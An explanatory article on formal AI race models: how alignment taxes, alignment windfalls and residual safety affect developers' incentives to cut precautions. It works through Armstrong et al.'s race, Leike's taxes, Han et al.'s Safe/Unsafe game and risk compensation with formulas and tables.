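# AI race models when alignment work makes products more valuable

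## Race models and the cost of alignment work

A race model is a formal model in which competing developers choose how much to spend on safety and how much on winning. Some race models of artificial intelligence borrow from older economic work on patent races, where rival firms rush because only the first to finish gets the reward. In the AI versions, the prize is usually a lead in very powerful systems, and the danger is an accident that could hurt everybody, including the winner. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example in which several teams race to build the first AI, and each has a reason to skimp on precautions if that helps it finish first.

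Alignment work makes an AI system do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Race models rarely separate it from "safety", which they treat as a cost. Whether alignment work should count as a cost depends on how it affects the product.

### Why the usual race has too little safety

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a simple game, designed by Domingos and Han, that contains the whole mechanism. Two companies move along a track. Each round, a company picks either Safe, which costs a fee and moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after every round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and neither company knows which round will be the last. The company in the lead at the end wins a prize. Every Unsafe choice also raises the chance that the company loses everything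 it has earned, including the prize.

Suppose a race happens to last nine rounds. A company that plays Safe throughout finishes on 9. A rival that plays Safe eight times and Unsafe once finishes on 9.5 and wins the prize. If the prize is large and a single Unsafe round adds little risk, the gamble is worth taking, and the careful company has the same reason to take it. Once both do, each has the same odds of winning as before but faces more risk.

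In other models, firms divide a budget instead of choosing between the two moves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work) split scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

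In these models, "too little safety" means less than the firms would choose if they could bind each other to a common rule. The result follows from the assumption that a dollar or chip used for safety can't also be used to win the race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs' use of resources in more detail. Each lab divides all its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. To isolate the incentive to go faster, Gan fixes the safety share and leaves income from customers out of the labs' payoff. That is sensible for this purpose, but it means that a lab in the model can't earn anything by selling a better-behaved system, so the model can't be used to study what happens when customers want one.

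### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the time, money and performance a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version. If aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, developers must choose between a dangerous system and no useful system. Most people who use the term expect the tax to fall somewhere in between.

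Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, split the cost of alignment work into lost performance, development expense and delay.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned. Say an unaligned model solves 80 percent of a set of coding problems and the aligned version solves 76 percent. It's hard to judge how much those four points matter, so Leike proposed measuring the tax in extra computing, which is easier to put a price on. If the aligned model needs T percent more computing when it answers to get back to 80 percent, the tax is T percent. One way to recover performance is "best-of-n", which means having the model write n answers and keeping the best. An aligned model that needs best-of-2 on every task uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100 percent.

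Leike's next example has a slip in it. If a model needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of its tasks, he wrote, the tax is 4 × 10% = 40%. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post that excerpted the essay, redid the sum. A tenth of the tasks now cost four times as much and the other nine tenths cost what they did before:

4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130%

That is 30 percent more than the original bill, so the tax is 30 percent. The commenter is right. Leike counts the first of the four answers as an extra, although the unaligned model would have written one answer anyway. He leaves the first answer out in his best-of-2 example, so the two calculations are inconsistent. In general, if a share p of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is p × (n − 1), ignoring the cost of picking the best answer.

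The difference is proportionally largest for small n. Best-of-2 on a tenth of tasks is a 10 percent tax, while Leike's shortcut would give 20 percent. He thought even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because developers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He gave OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a possible example. It launched with conservative safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and won more users. He added that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

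Development taxes are what a company spends on aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate its answers. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike put this tax at 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, which he called a rough guess. He also thought most of the tax did not depend on the size of the model. If so, to use made-up figures, $10 million of alignment work would add 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million model but 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion one. The tax should therefore shrink as a share of the total as models grow, unless companies assign bigger alignment teams to bigger models, as Leike expected them to.

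Finally, alignment work delays deployment, because a trained model can't be released until it is aligned enough. Developers work through the steps in sequence. They collect prompts and sample answers, train the model on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, train the first model against the second, and evaluate the result. Leike estimated that this took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months by the time he was writing, since the team could reuse data and code. If customers would have paid $20 million a month for the unaligned model, again an invented figure, a nine-month delay costs $180 million and a three-month delay costs $60 million. He did not expect the delay to keep shrinking by itself, because models will eventually do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and the old pipeline won't work on them.

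Even a monopolist has reason to avoid alignment work that weakens its product, raises its costs or delays its launch. Competition adds another reason, because a rival will serve the customers the company loses.

A much higher tax may be acceptable for a system that doesn't have to compete in a market. Leike's example is an AI system that a lab uses internally to do alignment research. If that research would cost 1 percent of the price of developing the next model, a performance tax of 1,000 percent would raise the cost to 11 percent. A lab might well pay that, provided the tax doesn't compound from one generation of models to the next. Delay would still be a problem, because alignment research has to keep up with the models it is about.

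### When the work pays for itself

Some alignment work brings in more than it costs. Under a 2024 definition, an alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) and to have a net positive effect on its bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. An alignment tax is defined the same way, except that the expected effect on the bottom line is net negative.

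The usual example of alignment work that makes a product more valuable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. It is expensive up front and produces a model customers would rather use. A less obvious example is Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant. The assistant breaks a research question into small steps that follow standard methods for reviewing evidence, and a person can check each step. Customers' reputations depend on the answers, so the checking is a large part of what they pay for. By contrast, making image-recognition models resist deliberately doctored pictures tends to make them less valuable to most buyers, who only have ordinary pictures, because the models tend to do somewhat worse on those.

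A windfall is measured net of costs, whereas Leike's taxes are separate costs, so RLHF can carry a development tax of 5 to 20 percent and still be a windfall. The definition of a windfall depends on what a company expects, and companies can miss windfalls because start-ups mostly look close to what already works and a firm that finds one has good reason to keep it secret. The definition also covers only one year, so work that prevents a disaster in year four counts as a tax even if it is a good investment.

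People disagree about how much of alignment work also makes products more valuable. Rinehart (2026) thinks a great deal of it does. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, he argues that competition in AI has been a race to the bottom, but one towards more alignment, because the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, expresses a similar hope about techniques that make a system more capable by making it aligned. If such techniques exist, even a developer with no interest in safety would have to adopt them to keep up.

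One reply to that essay points out that people use "alignment tax" for quantities that can move in opposite directions. One is the average amount by which alignment work reduces AI's usefulness, which may well be negative. Another is the gap in difficulty between building the easiest friendly transformative AI and building the easiest dangerous one. Every alignment technique in commercial use could be profitable while the dangerous system remained easier to build. This seems right, and it limits how much one can infer from the commercial benefits of alignment work today.

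A second commenter draws a finer distinction, within a single technique. The example is an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the plan will work makes the agent better at its job, and so more valuable as a product. Also checking whether the plan will harm somebody takes a little longer without making the product more valuable, so it is a small alignment tax.

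### What is left after performance

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, arrived at a general version of this distinction through an argument about cars. He had written in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety when safety trades off against performance. A reader objected that competition often improves safety, since parents pay extra for safer baby products and carmakers advertise crash protection.

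Dafoe accepted that, and replied that competition will supply safety where it helps a company win. But safety and performance are hard to separate, so "safety" in a race model is best read as a residual, meaning the safety that remains after setting aside everything that contributes to performance. Competition neglects this residual safety.

If residual safety is defined as the part that doesn't help anyone win, the claim that a race leaves it undone is circular, and no evidence about customers could refute it. The definition does move the argument to more useful questions. Both sides agree that at least some safety work sells, but it is still unclear how much is left over and how dangerous it is to leave that part undone. A market might pay for nine tenths of all alignment work, by cost, and the missing tenth could be trivial or could be the part needed to prevent a catastrophe. The remainder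 can also change as systems do, so a measurement on this year's models may not hold for later ones.

The incentive to pay for safety depends largely on whom a failure hurts. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, so the buyer has a reason to pay for it. A fault that forces a recall hurts the carmaker, so the carmaker has a reason to avoid it. A heavy, high front end makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, but neither the buyer nor the carmaker is paying on the pedestrian's behalf. That harm is an externality: a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the price.

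Buyers can overlook even harm to themselves. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2 percent of its buyers chose them. Customers may therefore want, and pay for, less protection than they need.

The reader who objected to Dafoe blamed the whole problem on externalities, saying that safety would not be a big worry if AGI threatened only its developers and their customers. Dafoe thought this went too far. In an all-pay auction, where even the losers pay their bids, people waste money competing for a prize although each bidder spends only their own money. The Safe and Unsafe game is similar, because a setback eliminates only the company that took the risk. The effect on safety depends on how much a little extra effort improves a developer's odds of winning. It barely helps a developer who is far ahead or far behind, but it can help enormously when two developers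 are nearly tied, which is when residual safety suffers most.

Gan's model allows a rough comparison of the two forces. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each of three labs counts only a third of the damage its extra speed does to the industry. The second is the contest for the prize. In a scenario where racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the forces. Where the chance is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent. Gan presents these as results from assumed inputs, but both forces look substantial. The common rule is also a modest standard, because it counts only what the labs stand to lose, not losses to everyone else.

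Judging a particular piece of alignment work requires facts that race models usually take for granted. These are how much the work reduces performance, how much money and time it takes, how much of it a buyer can observe before paying or soon after, and whether skipping it harms the customer, the developer, or people who never chose to use the system.

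## The winner-takes-all race with a lower or negative alignment tax

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues designed, every unit of precaution reduces a team's progress by the same amount. Adding one parameter lets that amount vary, and the model can still be solved by hand. Most later race models still assume that safety slows progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, treats the alignment tax as extra computing and time that slow development.

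### The original race

Each team has a capability, which stands for how fast it could get there with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. The model draws these capabilities at random between 0 and some maximum, which is 1 in the examples that follow. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions), and its score is

score = capability − s

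The team with the highest score builds the AI. Precautions lower a team's score so much that a team with the best possible capability and complete precautions scores 0, the same as a team with no capability and no precautions.

The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk, because nobody uses their systems.

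A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an e of 0.4 as meaning that a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on both how much a team fears a disaster and how much it hates losing. A developer that thought a disaster ten times as bad as losing would have an e of 0.1, however badly it wanted to win.

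### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader has a capability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.5, so the lead is 0.2. Both have an enmity of 0.8.

The leader's payoff from winning is its own safety level, so it wants s as high as possible without losing the race. The constraint is that the runner-up can undercut it by dropping precautions until its score is higher. To do that, the runner-up has to choose a safety level below s − lead, and since that level is also its payoff from winning, undercutting is worth just under s − lead. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut if

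s − lead ≤ (1 − e) × s

which rearranges to

s ≤ lead / e

The leader picks the highest level that satisfies this, up to the maximum of 1. In the example, that level is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the race ends in disaster 75 percent of the time.

The leader's safety level settles at 0.25 because the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it there. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would make winning worth just under 0.05, while losing is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2. Winning would then be worth just under 0.2 and losing only 0.08, so the runner-up would undercut, the leader would cut in reply, and they would continue until the leader was back at 0.25. Teams further behind have even less reason to undercut, so they don't affect the result.

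This matches the formula in the paper, which is slightly optimistic because somewhat lower safety levels are also stable when e is below 1. In the example, the leader could be stuck anywhere from 0.2 to 0.25 if the runner-up kept its own safety exactly 0.2 lower. Outcomes below 0.25 require the runner-up to take so few precautions that it would regret winning, so ignoring them seems reasonable.

Two teams that are exactly tied have a lead of zero, and the formula then gives zero safety for any enmity above zero.

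### Lowering the tax

Now let the score be

score = capability − t × s

where t is the alignment tax. The original model is the case t = 1. What follows from this change is worked out here and is not a published result.

To beat a leader at safety level s, the runner-up now has to go below s − lead / t. The rest of the argument is the same, and the leader's safety becomes

s = lead / (t × e), up to a maximum of 1

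With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's level of precaution is 0.25 at t = 1, 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 1 at t = 0.25. The leader takes complete precautions whenever the tax is no larger than lead / e, so the tax can still be positive.

A lower tax helps because it makes cutting safety a poor way to catch up. At t = 0.25, the runner-up has to give up 0.8 of its safety to close a capability gap of 0.2. That would leave it with a 20 percent chance of a working system, and it already values losing to a fully safe leader at 0.2.

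At a tax of zero, precautions don't affect who wins, so every team takes all of them. At a negative tax, they help a team win. In both cases the model predicts no disasters, even when teams are tied. This is the strongest version of the optimistic view, in which developers who care only about winning do all possible safety work.

In the extended model, dividing every score by a positive tax t doesn't change who wins, and it turns the score into capability / t − s. A lower tax is therefore equivalent to a wider range of capabilities with the original tax. Armstrong and colleagues call the top of the capability range µ, and Bova and colleagues interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. With capabilities between 0 and 1, a tax of t is the same as µ = 1/t, so the published formulas can be used to check the extension. Armstrong and colleagues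 thought µ was hard to change because the technology largely determines it, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. Research that lowers the alignment tax is an example.

The tax and the enmity appear in the formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect on the leader. Bova and colleagues studied a way to lower enmity, the Windfall Clause, under which developers pledge to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI. (The name is unrelated to alignment windfalls.) If developers valued donated money as highly as money they kept, a pledge of half the prize would halve the effective enmity and raise the leader's safety as much as halving the alignment tax would.

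### The average race

Nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be, so it makes sense to average over it. Take two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an enmity of 1. Small leads are more common than large ones, because a lead of x has density 2(1 − x), and the average lead is a third. If the lead is smaller than t, the chance of disaster is 1 − x/t. If it is larger, the chance is zero. For taxes up to 1, the overall risk is

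∫ (1 − x/t) × 2(1 − x) dx, from x = 0 to x = t, which equals t − t²/3

Substituting µ = 1/t into Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives the same expression. Their paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. The same substitution in those formulas gives the rest of the table.

| Alignment tax | Risk if teams know all capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if nobody knows any |
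|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they are all in the same position. At a tax of 0.5 or less, cutting corners improves their odds of winning too little to justify the extra danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. At low taxes, this makes the risk proportional to the square of the tax, so halving the tax cuts the risk to a quarter.

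When teams know each other's capabilities, any close race is dangerous, including one between two strong teams, and halving a small tax only cuts the risk by about half. This case is probably the most like the AI industry, where developers publish test scores and watch each other's releases, although they also keep unreleased models private.

Even a small positive tax leaves close races dangerous. At t = 0.1, 81 percent of races have a lead of at least 0.1 and are completely safe. The remaining 19 percent end in disaster about half the time, which accounts for the entire 10 percent overall risk of disaster.

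Races are closer when there are more teams. With five teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk is 83 percent at a tax of 1, 67 percent at 0.5, 45 percent at 0.25 and 22 percent at 0.1. Halving the tax from 1 to 0.5 thus lowers the risk for five teams to about the level for two teams at the full tax.

These percentages depend on the even spread of capabilities and on an enmity of 1, the harshest value the paper considers, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model also holds capability fixed, whereas real developers might respond to a lower tax by building more powerful systems.

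### When only part of safety pays

A model with a single alignment tax applies the same penalty to every precaution. But some precautions also make a system work better, as a commenter pointed out on the LessWrong forum page *ai arms race*. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) notes that people disagree about whether safety and capabilities are separate at all.

Dafoe's notion of residual safety can go into the model by splitting safety into a part that pays, p, and a residual part, r. Both run from 0 to 1, and avoiding disaster requires both:

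chance of no disaster = p × r

The paying part adds to the score, at a rate g, and the residual part subtracts from it, at a rate t:

score = capability + g × p − t × r

Every team sets p to 1, since doing so improves both its score and its chance of avoiding disaster. Every score then contains the same bonus g, which cancels when teams compare scores. What remains is the earlier race with r in place of s, and the leader's residual safety is

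r = lead / (t × e), up to a maximum of 1

The leader's choice of residual safety doesn't depend on g, the amount added to a team's score by safety work that makes the product more valuable. Suppose doing all of this work raises the score by 1.5 and full residual safety lowers it by 1. A fully aligned system then outscores a completely unaligned one by 0.5, so the total alignment tax is negative. But a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 still chooses a residual safety of 0.25, and the race ends in disaster 75 percent of the time.

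Each team compares a fully aligned system with one that has only the profitable alignment, rather than with a completely unaligned one, and the partly aligned system scores higher. Evidence that alignment work is profitable overall therefore doesn't settle the argument about races. The argument depends on the tax on the unprofitable part, and preventing deception that customers can't see is an obvious candidate for that part.

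One of two good optimistic replies to this is that t may depend on the profitable work. If research that makes a product more reliable also makes the residual alignment work easier, then t falls, and risk falls with it. The model can't determine how large this spillover is, but it implies that the spillover is the important thing to measure.

The other reply is that the model makes neglecting the residual part as dangerous as possible, since a winner with no residual safety always causes a disaster. Suppose such a winner caused a disaster only one time in ten. With a tax of 1, the leader in the example could then keep its residual safety at 0.2, because a runner-up that abandoned residual safety would only draw level. The risk would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent instead of 75 percent. The leader takes slightly fewer precautions than before, since the runner-up has less to fear from recklessness,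 but the race is much safer.

The size of t matters most if neglecting the residual part is likely to be catastrophic. People who think commercial pressure will be enough may believe that the residual part takes few resources, or that it matters little. These claims need different evidence.

### Who finds the windfall

So far every team has received the same bonus from profitable alignment work. In practice, one company may find an alignment windfall before the others do. If a windfall is worth 0.1 of capability and the tax is 1, the effect on the leader's residual safety depends on who has it:

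| Who finds the windfall | Lead | Leader's residual safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams, or neither | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The runner-up only | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| The leader only | 0.3 | 0.375 |

These effects are symmetrical at a tax of 1, but not when the tax is low enough for the leader to be fully safe already. At t = 0.25 the leader starts at complete safety, so a windfall for the leader can't raise safety any further, but one for the runner-up cuts it to 0.5. The most dangerous windfall is one just large enough to close the gap, because a tie leaves no safety. A larger one puts the runner-up in front, and the new leader can take some safety precautions again.

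A technique that makes residual safety cheaper is different from one that makes the product better. Call the leader's tax T and the runner-up's tax U. Repeating the undercutting argument with two taxes gives

r = lead / (T − (1 − e) × U), up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 and a starting tax of 1, a technique that halves the tax gives a residual safety of 0.5 if both teams use it, 0.67 if only the leader does, and 0.22 if only the runner-up does. Lowering only the runner-up's tax reduces safety because the runner-up can then undercut the leader on safety and still end up with a reasonably safe system, which makes undercutting more attractive.

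The leader is safer when it keeps an alignment technique to itself, but whoever invents the technique may not know who will be ahead when it matters. Publishing can therefore be safer on average. If the team that has the technique is equally likely to be the leader or the runner-up, secrecy gives an average residual safety of 0.44, compared with 0.5 from sharing.

Other race models also make safety depend on the lead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. When the two are close together and don't fear a catastrophe enough, the only stable outcome is that both race. In other cases the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake. In *Racing to the precipice*, capabilities are known and the runner-up never wins, so its recklessness matters only as a threat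 to the leader. Roussel and colleagues allow for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, so a reckless laggard sometimes gets there first. A windfall for the laggard could then do damage both by frightening the leader and by giving a careless team a better chance of winning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar result in a model with two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily. In one pattern of play, the firm behind always races, while the firm ahead races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Neither firm controls the rate of alignment progress in this model, so that progress is neither a tax nor a windfall for them.

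A close race is dangerous only if a team can still get ahead. In Gan's idealised version of open source, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab has a lead. The labs slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together, because no lab can win the prize by speeding up and each bears all the danger its research adds. Gan points out that real releases come late and leave things out, but the comparison still suggests that a windfall everybody shares is much less worrying than one that only the runner-up has.

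Shared windfalls also make every firm richer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the market is small or large.

### A race with customers along the way

Teams in the Armstrong model earn nothing until the race ends, so product value can only enter the model as extra capability. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers also sell products during the race. The Safe and Unsafe game in the previous section is a version of this second model.

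As in that game, SAFE costs a fee c, and UNSAFE is faster. In every round the two developers share a fixed market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize. For the SAFE developer, the fee resembles Leike's development tax, and the lost speed resembles his time-to-deployment tax.

The paper's standard values are b = 4, c = 1 and a speed of 1.5 for UNSAFE, against 1 for SAFE. Leaving aside the prize and the risk of disaster, a developer earns the following in each round:

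| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

When the two differ, for instance, the UNSAFE developer gets 1.5/2.5 of the market, which is 2.4. The SAFE one gets the other 1.6 and pays 1 for its precautions. UNSAFE is ahead by 1.4 in both columns, and this isn't a coincidence of the numbers. In general the gap is

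c + b × (speed − 1) / (2 × (speed + 1))

whatever the rival does.

In another extension worked out here, careful work makes the product better, and customers pay the SAFE developer an extra v per round. SAFE beats UNSAFE only if v is greater than the gap, which is 1.4 with the standard values. The precautions account for 1 of that, and the other 0.4 comes from the market share that the developer loses by being slower. If customers pay an extra 1.2, they more than cover the cost of the precautions, but the developer is still 0.2 a round better off without them.

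If SAFE were as fast as UNSAFE, v would only have to exceed c, but if UNSAFE were three times as fast, v would have to exceed 2. Alignment work that saves time can therefore be worth as much as work that customers will pay for. A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets careful developers reward each other by speeding each other up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In several scenarios this made development faster while keeping it safe, without holding back worthwhile innovation as punishing unsafe developers sometimes did. An alignment technique that speeds up its own developer would have a similar effect without requiring anyone else to give anything up.

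The extra v is new money, which doesn't come out of the rival's pocket. Alignment might instead only help a company take customers from its competitors. Suppose the SAFE product is q times as attractive as the UNSAFE one, and developers share the same fixed b in proportion to speed times attractiveness. SAFE is then the better choice only if

q > speed × (b + 2c) / (b − 2c)

With the standard values, q must be greater than 4.5, meaning customers would have to find the safer product more than 4.5 times as attractive for it to be worth making. The threshold is this high because the market's size is fixed, so there is little extra to win, and precautions cost 1 each round. If precautions cost nothing, a q of 1.5 would be enough. So it matters a lot whether alignment makes the market bigger or only moves customers between products.

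Han and colleagues included their own market penalty. In each round an UNSAFE developer may be found out, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round. With the standard values, a developer facing an UNSAFE rival does better with SAFE than UNSAFE once the chance of being found out is above about 43 percent, because the careful developer gets the whole market whenever its rival is exposed. Against a SAFE rival the chance has to be above 58 percent. Between those two figures a developer does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so the market could support one careful developer and one careless one. Where customers have no way of finding out, the penalty is zero and the careful developer has to rely on v alone.

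Companies also differ in how many rivals they face. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) reran the race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became less common in almost all the conditions they tried. If that carries over to real markets, a company that has many competitors and finds safety profitable could influence more of the industry than its own share.

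Real people don't respond to payoffs as neatly as the formulas assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play the race in pairs online, with the payoffs in the table, a prize for the winner and a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent of losing everything. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 60 percent as at 90 percent. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and less likely when they were ahead, although the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. The payoff for Safe was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show how many more players would have chosen Safe for an extra 1.4 a round. It does suggest that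 a company's position in the race may influence its decisions more than a modest change in revenue.

The discussion so far leaves out the prize and the risk of disaster, and both can matter more than what customers pay. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever is doing better. SAFE then tends to spread if it earns more on average than UNSAFE against an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals. An UNSAFE developer loses everything with some probability, and the winner's prize is 10,000.

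Suppose unsafe development carries a 60 percent risk of losing everything and no chance of being found out. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, and SAFE spreads once v is above 0.08, because the developer's own fear of disaster is almost enough by itself. If the race takes a hundred rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and v has to be above 20, which is five times the entire market in each round. No plausible improvement in the product would be enough.

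A lab that depends on its revenue and expects to compete for decades is more like a developer in the long race, where even a small gain in product value can change the developer's plans. A lab that thinks a decisive prize is a few years away is more like a developer in the short race. Even if it sells the same products to the same customers, their preference for safer products might not change its plans.

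## When safer methods lead developers to take more risk

The formulas for a lower alignment tax hold each team's capability fixed, so lowering the tax with a safety method that every team can use always makes the race safer. This result may not hold if developers respond by building more powerful systems.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to his, found little or no effect. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), Philip Trammell says he doesn't think the effect can be zero, because drivers would take more care if steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. He also points out that the effect is hard to measure because drivers may take years to notice that their cars have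 become safer. The size of the effect probably varies a lot between activities.

### Spending safety on performance

In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to competing AI developers. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to build an interactive version of the model, introduces it with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns how to use it. The group then asks why the systems that companies release several years later are as risky as before.

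The model starts with a curve that gives the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, and a bigger reward if there is no disaster. These invented figures show what a breakthrough that halves the risk at every level of performance does to the curve:

| Performance | Risk before the breakthrough | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
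| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 120 | 20% | 10% |
| 140 | 32% | 16% |

A developer that keeps its performance at 100 cuts its risk from 10 to 5 percent with the safer method. But raising performance to 120 now adds only 5 points of risk instead of 10, and the extra performance still helps just as much against rivals. The increase may therefore be worthwhile when it wasn't before, and if the developer makes it, its risk goes back to 10 percent.

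Its rivals have the same reason to move. Once everybody is at 120, each developer has the same odds of winning as when everybody was at 100, but runs twice the risk it would have run at 100 with the safer methods. A developer that stayed at 100 would have been safer but would probably have lost. Modeling Cooperation notes that the total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considers unlikely to hold.

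The breakthrough still reduces risk if developers are already at the limit of performance, beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Suppose the limit is 120 and developers who don't worry much about safety are already there. The breakthrough cuts their risk from 20 to 10 percent, and they can't give up the added safety for more performance. A small safety improvement therefore helps most when developers are reckless. Developers who were holding back on performance may use a small improvement entirely to increase it, and only an improvement large enough to take them to the limit is sure to leave the world safer.

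The model leaves out the possibility that safety work also raises the limit. In a footnote, Modeling Cooperation says that some risk compensation would then occur even among developers at the limit, though probably less than among developers far from it. Alignment windfalls can easily raise the limit, because a system that follows instructions reliably can do jobs that an erratic one can't. In the table, if the breakthrough also raised the limit from 120 to 140, developers at the limit would end up with a risk of 16 percent instead of 10. That is still below the 20 percent they started with, but a larger increase in the limit could cancel the gain.

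### A lab with no rivals

Trammell works out the effect for a single lab, which makes it easier to see what drives it. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe, with

chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without the new AI than a catastrophe. So the lab maximises

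e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

One more unit of C raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The lab keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at

C = S − k

Suppose k is zero, so the lab considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe. With S = 10, it chooses C = 10, and the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent. If outsiders double the safety work to 20, the lab chooses C = 20, and the chance of survival is still 37 percent. The lab's expected payoff doubles from 3.7 to 7.4, but the increase in C cancels the entire safety gain. The same happens if the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S, which stays at two thirds however much safety work people do.

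If k is above zero, which Trammell presumes is more typical, safety work can backfire. The next table uses k = 5. It also includes a limit of 15 on C, because no lab can get unlimited benefits out of the technology available at a given time:

| Safety work S | Lab's choice of C | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 61% |
| 20 | 15 | 47% |
| 40 | 15 | 69% |
| 80 | 15 | 83% |

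At S = 5 the AI is so dangerous that the lab doesn't deploy it. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, so the chance of survival falls until the lab reaches the limit. After that, more safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell thinks aircraft followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers gain very little from reckless flying.

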